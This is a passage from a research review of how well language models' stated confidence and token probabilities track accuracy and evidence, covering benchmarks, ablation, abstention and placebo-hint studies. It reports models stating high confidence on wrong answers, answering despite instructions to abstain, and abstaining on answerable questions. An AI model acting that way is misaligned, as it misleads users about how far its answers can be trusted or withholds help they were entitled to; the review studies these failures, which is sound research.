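The unknowable questions are the closest this test comes to removing the evidence. The better models reported about 25% confidence on them, so their confidence did fall when they had nothing relevant to remember. It fell too far, because they guessed right considerably more often than one time in four. They still had some evidence, such as general knowledge about what colour kiosks tend to be. But the prompt defined 25 as guessing at random among the options, so a model only had to recognise this kind of question and repeat the number, which is easier than judging how much it knows about a half-remembered fact.

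Calibration looks much worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page ranks models on. The calibration error here is a root-mean-square version of ECE, which gives more weight to large gaps. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these results as of May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Sum |
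|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |

The last column adds accuracy and calibration error. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so this sum is roughly the highest that a model's average confidence could have been. It is about as high for the strong models as for the weak ones, so the strong models' smaller calibration errors could come entirely from getting more questions right, without any more caution about the rest. Exceptions include the second-ranked entry on Scale Labs' later leaderboard, which has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20, so its average confidence was at most about 67%.

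These errors partly reflect how the makers built the exam. They accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it, which favours questions that look easier to models than they are. The answer key also has mistakes. According to an earlier version of the article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated this finding. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is scored as overconfident. Still, these flaws seem unlikely to explain gaps of 40 or 50 points.

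The same model can be nearly calibrated on one task and far off on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy, while some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by more than 20 points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that when GPT-5.6 Sol had documents to read, it reported about 98% confidence on answers that were right only 82% of the time.

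The widest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate that chance for each. An audit removed 13. The model's average estimate for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it settled only 10%, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. Selecting problems this way makes overconfidence likely, because the selection will include many problems whose difficulty the model underestimated. The estimates were somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714, though this rests on only nine successes. The model was also predicting whether it would find a proof, not judging an answer it had already given.

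*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured calibration on proof exercises. The lowest average calibration errors were 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, however, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point and Gemini 3.1 by 12, a large difference for a user who acts only on near-certain answers.

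Some developers and testers measure abstention instead, which is a cruder report of confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall without documents or search. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5. It abstained less often and gave more right and more wrong answers. The news report *Behold Mythos!* describes a similar pattern for Claude Fable 5, which ranked first of all models tested for recalling facts but fifteenth for abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong.

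### Models compared with people

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on yes-or-no reasoning problems. An algorithm generated the problems, which had known answers and were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five OpenAI and Meta models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, answered the problems and rated their confidence. People recruited online each answered ten of 2,000 such problems and gave the probability that each answer was right.

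People were right 66% of the time and reported 70% confidence on average, so they were overconfident by four points. The models were overconfident by 20 points (o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people but much more confident. Average confidence was very similar across models, though their accuracy differed widely.

People and models were closest in accuracy when they reported 100% confidence. People were right 81% of the time at that level, close to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For each ten-point drop in stated confidence, accuracy fell by about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, about 15 for Llama 3.1 and only about 5 for people. At the 25-point rate, a model that is right 85% of the time when it reports 100% might be right only 60% of the time when it reports 90%. People reported 50% more often than any other level, for nearly 35% of their answers, and were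 right 54% of the time when they did.

Sun and colleagues read the steep slope as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know least about a subject to overrate themselves most. They suggest that a model cannot detect what its training data left out. A simpler explanation could be that the models' reported confidence varies much less than their accuracy. In that case the reports still separate better answers from worse ones, and a user could correct for the difference, for example by treating 90% as 60%. Participants in Massey and Wu's experiments similarly responded in the right direction to differences in the quality of their signals, but by too little. By contrast, the reports of the people in Sun and colleagues' study seem to have varied more than their accuracy did, although random variation in how people choose a number would also flatten their slope.

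In a second experiment, people saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points. Their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's confidence did not make them significantly more accurate than seeing the answer alone.

The large human advantage that Sun and colleagues found may not hold for newer models. All five models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the one ConfidenceBench volunteer did about as well as the best models of early 2026, though one person is too few for a firm comparison.

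### How measurement changes the verdict

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated, partly because token probability depends so heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the text before the answer reversed which score had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). The gap between the scores changed by an average of 0.287, almost as much as the original gap of 0.304.

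The average token probability of the answers was below accuracy in 18 of 20 settings when it was measured after a bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 when it was measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. So the higher values, measured after the original prompt, usually looked better calibrated where the model got most questions right, but never where it got most of them wrong.

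The prompt also changed how well token probability ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence. This may be because a bare question leaves the form of the reply open, so the token probability reflects uncertainty about whether to start with the answer or with a full sentence, as well as uncertainty about the facts.

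Kim and Kang also replaced the model's answer with a correct one or with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and had the model write only the probability that the answer was correct. These probabilities differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, changed with how a correct answer was written, and were biased toward the model's own wrong answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests the effect of authorship by placing an identical answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's. As Kim and Kang describe the result, a chat model is more confident when the answer is its own, even though the facts behind it are the same.

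The timing of a confidence report matters less for factual questions than for logic problems. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence models report before and after answering. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, waiting until after the answer hardly improved calibration and made it slightly worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On logic problems, waiting made the same model's calibration substantially worse. If a model's confidence is about as well calibrated before it answers a trivia question as after, that confidence may mostly reflect how familiar the question looks.

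Models also report few distinct confidence values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Such ties make it hard to compare methods of estimating confidence by discarding the least confident answers and measuring the accuracy of the rest. An evaluator has to keep or discard all the answers tied at 95% together, which leaves a gap in the curve of accuracy against the share of answers kept. Depending on how the evaluator fills that gap, agreement across samples ranked best or worst among the methods.

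Their remedy is to average the numbers the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "80" a probability of 0.4, the score is 89 instead of 95. This improved on the plain reports by 2.3 points on their measure, without extra model computation. A model could keep writing 95% while the underlying probabilities shift, so an experimenter who records only the written number might miss a small response to the evidence.

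An average can also hide the fact that confidence carries no information about individual answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* asked six leading models to guess writers' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence report was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the guess was right. Judging age from prose is an unusual task that gives a model little evidence, and AUROCs on factual questions are mostly higher.

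### Does confidence follow the amount of training text?

Accuracy depends on how much text a model has seen about a fact. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% with ten such documents to over 55% with ten thousand. To be calibrated at every document count, a model's confidence would have to rise in the same way.

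*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare, arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the chance that a new question is about a fact the text never mentions, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. A pretrained model that always answers will therefore be wrong at least about that often, minus small corrections and a term for miscalibration. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday questions.

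The bound applies to errors, which a calibrated model could make with suitably low confidence. For a birthday it has never seen, it would give each date a probability of about 1 in 365 and would almost certainly be wrong if it had to name one. So the rarity of a fact explains why a model gets it wrong, but not why the model would report 95% confidence in its answer.

Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers often use popularity as a substitute for counts from that text. *Popular but Wrong* (2025), for example, uses Wikipedia and the related database Wikidata to measure how popular films, songs and basketball players are, and how often a question's subject occurs together with the answer. It uses these counts alongside the model's own confidence to detect errors. Popularity measures how familiar a subject is, but only the count of subject and answer together is close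 to an amount of evidence. A famous actor may appear in millions of documents, none of which shows where the actor went to school.

Models can be as confident in an answer that is merely familiar as in one they have evidence for. In multiple-choice questions from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether they chose an obscure name or a popular one, even though accuracy was 0.45 for the obscure choices and 0.03 for the popular ones. Since 0.03 is far below guessing, popular names were probably wrong in nearly all of these questions, and they would do better in ordinary ones. When the correct option was "None of the above", the models chose it only 11% of the time and picked the most popular name 34% of the time.

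The models' confidence hardly rose as the volume of text increased. Popularity seems to have affected which answer they chose much more than how sure they were of it.

### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, examined the published training text of open models, mainly the OLMo family. Each model answered questions from five datasets and, after each answer, gave the probability that the answer was correct. For each question, the researchers used a keyword search to find ten training examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply.

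The next step was to estimate which examples had more influence on the reported number. A gradient is a list of values that describe how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's penalty on a piece of text. If $g_d$ is the gradient for a training example and $g_c$ the gradient for the exchange that ends in the confidence report, the influence score is

$$\psi = \frac{g_d \cdot g_c}{\|g_d\|\,\|g_c\|}$$

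A high score means that learning from the training example would also have made the confidence report more likely. Xia and colleagues paired every topic example with every confidence example for the same question. They then divided the number of pairs in which the topic example scored higher by the number in which the confidence example scored higher.

| Model | Ratio over all datasets | Share of pairs won by topic examples |
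|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |

In the largest of the three models, text about confidence had more influence than text about the topic. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, discusses this alongside a related finding that confidence scores often stay the same when the meaning of an answer changes.

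However, the shares in the last column are all fairly close to half, and different summaries of the same data conflict. For OLMo2-13B, the most influential example was usually pretraining text about confidence, but the ten topic examples had a higher average score than the ten confidence examples. Only one model had more than seven billion parameters, so the comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of size. Further training with preferences or rewards raised the ratio in some models but not others.

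A more basic problem is that the ratio depends very little on whether the model reported 0.6 or 0.95, which is the choice that most needs explaining. When Xia and colleagues left the reported number out of the calculation, the ratio changed only from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. Because the search matches words, it can also miss a relevant document that uses different ones and retrieve an irrelevant one that happens to contain "confidence".

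Even a high ratio wouldn't show that confidence tracks evidence. A model asked who escaped from Alcatraz might draw its confidence from training text about the prison and still report the same number whether it had seen one such document or a thousand. In OLMo2-13B, topic examples had relatively more influence on questions the model answered correctly, which would make sense if its confidence drew on relevant text when it had some. The smaller OLMo models didn't show this pattern.

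## Does confidence fall when the evidence is taken away?

In a context ablation, an experimenter asks a model the same question with and without a text and compares its confidence. The experimenter can also remove only part of the text, as in Kim and colleagues' condition with half of the evidence.

### How far should confidence fall?

Confidence shouldn't usually fall to zero, because a model without the text can still answer from memory, as GPT-4o-mini did when it named the Denver Broncos. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be a model's accuracy with and without the text over many questions, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ its average confidence. If the model is calibrated in both conditions, then

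$$c_1 - c_0 = a_1 - a_0$$

The fall in confidence should be compared with the fall in accuracy rather than the amount of text removed. Deleting two thirds of a passage should leave confidence unchanged if the remaining third contains the answer.

Models can answer correctly from inadequate text without relying on memory alone. Joren and colleagues examined correct answers to questions that the text didn't settle. Some were lucky guesses between two options. In others, the text supplied one link in a chain of facts and the model supplied the rest. Some correct answers remained even after the researchers excluded questions the model could answer with no text. Experimenters therefore have to measure accuracy with the reduced text. If they assumed it was zero, justified confidence would look like overconfidence.

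In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) use similar reasoning to set five rules for comparing confidence with and without a document, assuming that the document is true. Three rules apply when the answer stays the same, and they match Kim and colleagues' requirements for supporting, contrary and irrelevant evidence. Under the other two, confidence should rise if the document changes the answer from wrong to right and fall if it changes the answer from right to wrong. Soudani and colleagues tested measures that use token probabilities or the spread of sampled answers. None satisfied all five rules, and the measures broke three of the rules in most cases.

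Not every violation is a fault. A model that is already certain of "Denver Broncos" can't become more certain when a document confirms it. The rules for changed answers are also based on the premise that any correct answer should get more confidence than any wrong one. Even a perfectly calibrated model would sometimes give a wrong answer more confidence than a correct one, since one in ten of its answers at 90% confidence is wrong.

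### Cutting passages short

Van Buuren took 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, with one question for each paragraph. GPT-4o-mini was given each question with the whole paragraph, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of its characters, or none of it. It answered each question ten times at each length, in one to three words, at a temperature of 0.7.

Van Buuren calls the 54 questions like the Broncos one "memorized", the 41 like the AFC one "biased" and the 175 with scattered answers "uncertain". By these definitions, the model missed each of the other 130 at least once in ten tries, even with the whole paragraph.

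On a subset of 148 "context-sensitive" questions, accuracy and agreement across samples were both 1.0 with the whole paragraph. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.05 but agreement only to 0.52. Van Buuren concludes that agreement fails to reflect missing information.

The way van Buuren chose the subset could produce much of this gap. A question qualified only if the model's accuracy on it fell by at least 0.6 without the paragraph. Without the paragraph, a calibrated model might give its most common answer five times out of ten on every question, and that answer might be right for half the questions. Where it is right, accuracy falls only from 1.0 to 0.5, so the question doesn't qualify. The qualifying questions are therefore ones where the most common answer is wrong. On those, agreement is 0.5 and accuracy can be close to zero, even though the model is calibrated over all the questions.

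Agreement among ten samples also overstates confidence. It can't fall below 0.1, since the most common answer must appear at least once, and chance alone usually gives some answer more than its expected share. If a model picks among twenty equally likely answers, each has a probability of 0.05, but the most common answer in ten samples makes up about 0.22 of them on average.

The memorized and biased cases are better evidence of overconfidence. Together they are the 95 questions that the model answered perfectly with the paragraph and consistently without it. Without the paragraph, agreement among its answers was at or near 1.0, but it was right on only 54 of the questions (57%). Neither chance variation among samples nor the rule for choosing the subset explains this gap.

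Van Buuren recommends a different summary of the same ten answers, their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of samples that give answer $k$. Entropy is zero when all the answers coincide and rises as they scatter. Unlike agreement, it takes account of how the less common answers are distributed. Four votes for one answer and six for another give a lower entropy than six for one answer and one each for four others, although agreement is 0.6 in both cases.

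Entropy followed the loss of accuracy somewhat more closely than agreement did. With half of each paragraph left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across the full sample and agreement explained 19%. But entropy isn't a probability. When van Buuren removed the paragraph, the answers about the theme of Super Bowl 50 had an entropy of 1.33, which doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. We therefore can't say how many percentage points entropy fell short by, as we can for agreement. In the biased cases, entropy is close to zero and gives no more warning than agreement does.

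The experiment covers only one small model from 2024, and it measures neither stated confidence nor token probability.

### Removing frames from a video

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, measured both stated confidence and answer probability on the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from up to 18 still frames and then from 6. One prompt asked for an answer and a confidence score. A second prompt asked only for a letter, and Ortiz took the probability of the most likely option. Ortiz also ran the second prompt with 6 frames from only the first or second half of each video.

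| Measure and change in evidence | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in average confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 18 frames to 6 | −3.8 | −2.8 |
| Token probability, 18 frames to 6 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| Token probability, first half only | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Token probability, second half only | −3.7 | +0.1 |

Ortiz compares the change in confidence with the two-thirds cut in frames and concludes that neither measure tracks the evidence. But stated confidence fell by about as much as accuracy did. It also remained useful for filtering answers. At a threshold of 0.71, cutting the frames reduced the share of questions with an accepted answer from 64% to 54%, while the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%.

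Stated confidence seems to respond somewhat more than token probability to lost evidence. With half of the video missing, accuracy fell by four or five points and token probability by at most one. But this result comes from one model on 300 questions, and the accuracy losses are small enough that chance may have affected them.

A related experiment in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) removed the models' own reasoning. Two models that process both images and text wrote out their reasoning about an image and then stated their confidence. Confidence fell slightly as the experimenters hid up to 75% of the reasoning, but returned to its original level or went above it when they hid all of it. This suggests that stated confidence depends little on the steps the model has just written. The models still had the image as evidence, so their confidence didn't have to fall.

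### Removing the correct option

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which they scored as the correct choice. Each of the five models gave an answer and a confidence score. For four of them, the researchers also computed the token probability of the chosen option.

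| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence after removal | Token probability after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.91 | 38% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 0.90 | 37% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.81 | 19% | 0.69 | not available |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 0.91 | 16% | 0.97 | 0.28 |
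| Mistral 7B | 50% | 0.99 | 24% | 1.00 | 0.66 |

GPT-5 chose the new option about half as often as GPT-4o and so picked wrong options more often, but its stated confidence fell by 12 points, more than any other model's. Only about a quarter of its wrong answers had a stated confidence above 0.8, compared with more than two thirds of GPT-4o's. Mistral 7B's stated confidence gave almost no warning that its answers were wrong.

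The study has no token probabilities for the original questions, so it can't show whether token probability fell less than stated confidence. The Llama figures are also doubtful. The reported share of confident wrong answers (83%) is larger than the reported share of all wrong answers (80%). The token probability of 0.28 is barely above 0.25, the lowest possible value for the most likely of four options. Either the model gave the options nearly equal probability, which is hard to reconcile with its 75% accuracy on the original questions, or there was a measurement error.

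The design also doesn't remove any clinical information, so a model that knows the right treatment can still identify it and notice that it isn't among the options. Strictly speaking, the correct answer is then "none of the above", not "insufficient information". The test measures whether a model rejects a bad set of options. High confidence in a wrong option is still a mistake, but it isn't a failure to notice missing evidence.

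In another part of the study, the researchers kept the options the same and added warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The questions were as complete as before, so accuracy hardly changed. Confidence hardly changed either, which was roughly correct, although the researchers interpret it as a failure.

The clinical study also has no baseline for abstention, because the original questions didn't include an option to abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) provided such a baseline in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic, each with the option "I abstain from answering". They also made a second version of each question, in which they replaced the correct option with another wrong one. Eight recent models answered each version three times without seeing the papers.

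| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the correct option raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 abstained 51% of the time when the correct option was missing, but the first column shows that it also abstained often when that option was present.

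The increases were small partly because the models often couldn't identify the correct option, so they couldn't detect its removal. Astra answered only 37% of the original questions, but the reported scores imply that about nine in ten of those answers were right. After the correct option was removed, it still chose a wrong one on 26% of the questions. It must therefore have chosen wrong options on many questions that it had been able to answer.

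### Abstaining when the text is insufficient

An abstention indicates that confidence is below some threshold, but not what the threshold is.

Joren and colleagues found that 45% of 115 difficult, hand-labelled questions came with text that didn't settle the answer. On that 45%, the five models they tested in 2024 abstained 50% to 73% of the time and gave wrong answers 15% to 40% of the time. In a separate comparison, supplying retrieved text reduced abstention from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of that reduction was appropriate, because the text answered some of the questions.

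The researchers also tested whether a model's confidence already reflected whether the text was sufficient. They trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the answering model's confidence in its own answer and another model's judgement of whether the text was sufficient. If confidence had fully reflected sufficiency, adding the second input would not have improved the predictions. In most cases, adding it raised accuracy by 2 to 10% among the answers kept. It made no difference on one set of multi-step questions for Gemma 2 27B, a weaker model that got most of them wrong.

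Later tests show that models sometimes answer when they should abstain and sometimes abstain when they could answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 30 models on text with deliberate flaws. Even leading models made the right decision about refusing less than half the time when several documents were involved, and neither larger size nor longer reasoning helped. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on every task with contradictory documents, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions it could have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study of small models by Setiawan (2026), in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

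The largest paired test is by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They made two versions of the text for each of more than 3,000 questions, one with the key information and one without it, and otherwise changed as little as possible. The prompt told models to use only the text and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient. Memory therefore doesn't justify an answer here as it would in an ordinary ablation. These are average results for some of the 39 open models and settings:

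| Model | Answered when the text was insufficient | Abstained when the text was sufficient | Made the right choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17% | 9% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 28% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 57% | 2% | 42% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 48% | 42% |

Most of the models answered too often. Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before replying, doubled the rate of unsupported answers for Qwen3.6-27B but nearly halved it for Qwen3.5-9B. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer after the researchers removed the information, and larger models usually did so more often. This suggests they were drawing on memory despite the instruction. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that training contributes to the problem by rewarding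 correct answers and treating every abstention as an error.

A model can also learn to abstain for reasons unrelated to evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that combine several facts, paired with sufficient text, and questions that need only one fact, paired with insufficient text. The model then answered 63% of the multi-fact questions when the text was insufficient and abstained on 62% of the single-fact questions when the text was sufficient. Swapping which kind of question had sufficient text in training reversed the pattern. The model had apparently learned which kind of question to answer. When the training data paired each question with both sufficient and insufficient text, the rates of answering with insufficient text and abstaining with sufficient text fell below 20% for both kinds of question. A test that uses one set of questions for sufficient text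 and another for insufficient text could miss this shortcut.

The newest commercial models do much better on a small test about satellite images. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes 12 questions that can't be answered from the available evidence, and each model attempted them three times. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol answered "insufficient evidence" in all 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did so in 35. Kimi K2.5 gave that answer in 20 attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

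The models with those near-perfect scores behaved very differently on 41 other questions that required a map and did have an answer. GPT-6 Astra abstained 59% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 8%. When they answered, Astra was right 98% of the time and Sol 78%. Astra may have had lower confidence in its reading of the maps, or it may have had a higher confidence threshold for answering. Abstention rates can't distinguish these explanations, but a stated probability for each answer could.

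## Does confidence rise when text is added that contains no evidence?

Relevant documents often make a model more confident. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested three open models on questions they answered correctly both with and without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the token probability of the answers in seven of twelve comparisons. The models may have responded to the evidence in the documents or just to the extra text. Oskamp's judges, whose confidence rose with each instalment of a case history, may also have responded just to having more to read.

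A placebo text, which lengthens the input as real evidence does but contains nothing relevant to the question, can separate these explanations. An experimenter measures confidence with no added text, with added evidence, and with the placebo. Under Bayes' rule, confidence should generally rise after useful evidence and stay level after the placebo. Both comparisons matter because a score that never changed would pass the placebo test.

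*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search made AI agents more overconfident, while tools that run code made them less so. It attributes the effect of search to noise in the retrieved text. But search results mix useful evidence, useless text and false statements, so without a placebo (added text that contains no evidence), the comparison can't show which of them raised confidence.

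### Useless hints in guessing games

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, ran a placebo test on two guessing games. In one, a model has to name a city from a series of questions and answers. In one example, the city is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia (the answer is Bogor, in Indonesia). The other resembles Twenty Questions, with yes-or-no answers about an object. The researchers had one language model give hints and another guess, and kept only the games in which the guesser found the answer and judged that nothing else fitted. They then replayed these fixed conversations to four open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

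They also used two sets of quiz questions in which the clues get easier. The answer to one question is the surname Coltrane. Its first clue describes an arranger of excerpts from Stravinsky's *The Firebird*, and its last describes the saxophonist behind the album *Giant Steps*, which gives the answer away. The question comes from *GRACE*, by Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), who held live contests between people and models and collected 1,749 records of timing, accuracy and confidence. The people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

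After each hint, the model made a guess, and Zhang and colleagues measured its confidence in that guess in five ways. They asked for stated confidence directly and after step-by-step reasoning, and they computed agreement across samples, P(True) and a new score called P(SUFFICIENT). To judge calibration, they grouped guesses by how much of the conversation the model had seen, and averaged the gap between accuracy and confidence over the $B$ groups:

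$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

To check whether confidence rose as hints accumulated, they used Kendall's $\tau$. For a conversation with $L$ turns, it compares every pair of turns:

$$\tau = \frac{N_{\text{up}} - N_{\text{down}}}{L(L-1)/2}$$

Here $N_{\text{up}}$ is the number of pairs in which the later turn has higher confidence, and $N_{\text{down}}$ is the number in which it has lower confidence. If confidence goes 20%, 40%, 30%, 70%, five pairs rise and one falls, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect reasoner wouldn't always score 1, because a hint can rule out the most likely city and leave several less likely ones, but its confidence in its best guess would rise on average.

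Directly stated confidence did badly in the city game. Across all turns, the models guessed correctly only 13 to 19% of the time, and their stated confidence had an InfoECE between 0.49 and 0.75 and a $\tau$ between −0.07 and 0.53. P(SUFFICIENT) did much better, with an InfoECE between 0.05 and 0.35 and a $\tau$ between 0.51 and 0.84. On the quiz questions, agreement across samples was about as well calibrated as P(SUFFICIENT). For most models and measures, confidence rose more steadily when the researchers asked about the true answer instead of the current guess, so some of the irregularity came from the models changing their guesses.

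Neither InfoECE nor $\tau$ can show that a score responds to the hints. A program that ignored the hints and reported the usual accuracy for each stage of the game would have an InfoECE of zero and a high $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the latest hint with a placebo. This might be "Does the city contain buildings?" in the city game or "Is it what it is?" in the object game, both answered "Yes". The table gives the change in confidence, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

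| Measure | City game, placebo | City game, real hint | Object game, placebo | Object game, real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked directly | −0.1 | +2.4 | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| Stated confidence, after reasoning | −0.2 | +5.7 | −0.7 | +3.4 |
| Agreement across samples | −1.8 | +9.8 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| P(True) | +5.6 | +14.1 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
| P(SUFFICIENT) | −10.7 | +3.6 | −3.9 | +12.5 |

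On average, placebos didn't raise stated confidence, but real hints hardly raised it either. Before the last hint in the city game, directly stated confidence already averaged 69 to 88%, depending on the model, far above the models' accuracy. The main problem in these games was that stated confidence started too high and responded too little to evidence.

In the city game, P(True) rose by an average of 5.64 points after a placebo, compared with 14.07 after a real hint. Two models account for the rise after placebos. For Llama 3.1 8B, the placebo raised P(True) by 11.75 points, more than the 9.69 points from the real hint. For Qwen2.5-72B, the placebo raised it by 14.61 points, half as much as the real hint did. P(True) hardly changed in Llama 3.1 70B and fell in Qwen2.5-7B. It also fell on average after placebos in the object game, so the models don't have a general tendency to become more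 confident as a conversation gets longer.

Placebos produced a statistically significant change in confidence in 18 of the 40 comparisons (five measures, four models and two games). If placebos had no effect, about two would be significant by chance. Real hints produced a significant change in 27.

### Asking whether the clues settle the answer

Zhang and colleagues measure P(SUFFICIENT) by asking the model whether the information given "sufficiently entails" that the proposed answer is correct, and taking the probability of "Yes". The other option covers information that is insufficient, allows other answers or contradicts the proposed one. The question is similar to Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, so a correct answer can get a low score if it was a lucky guess or came from memory.

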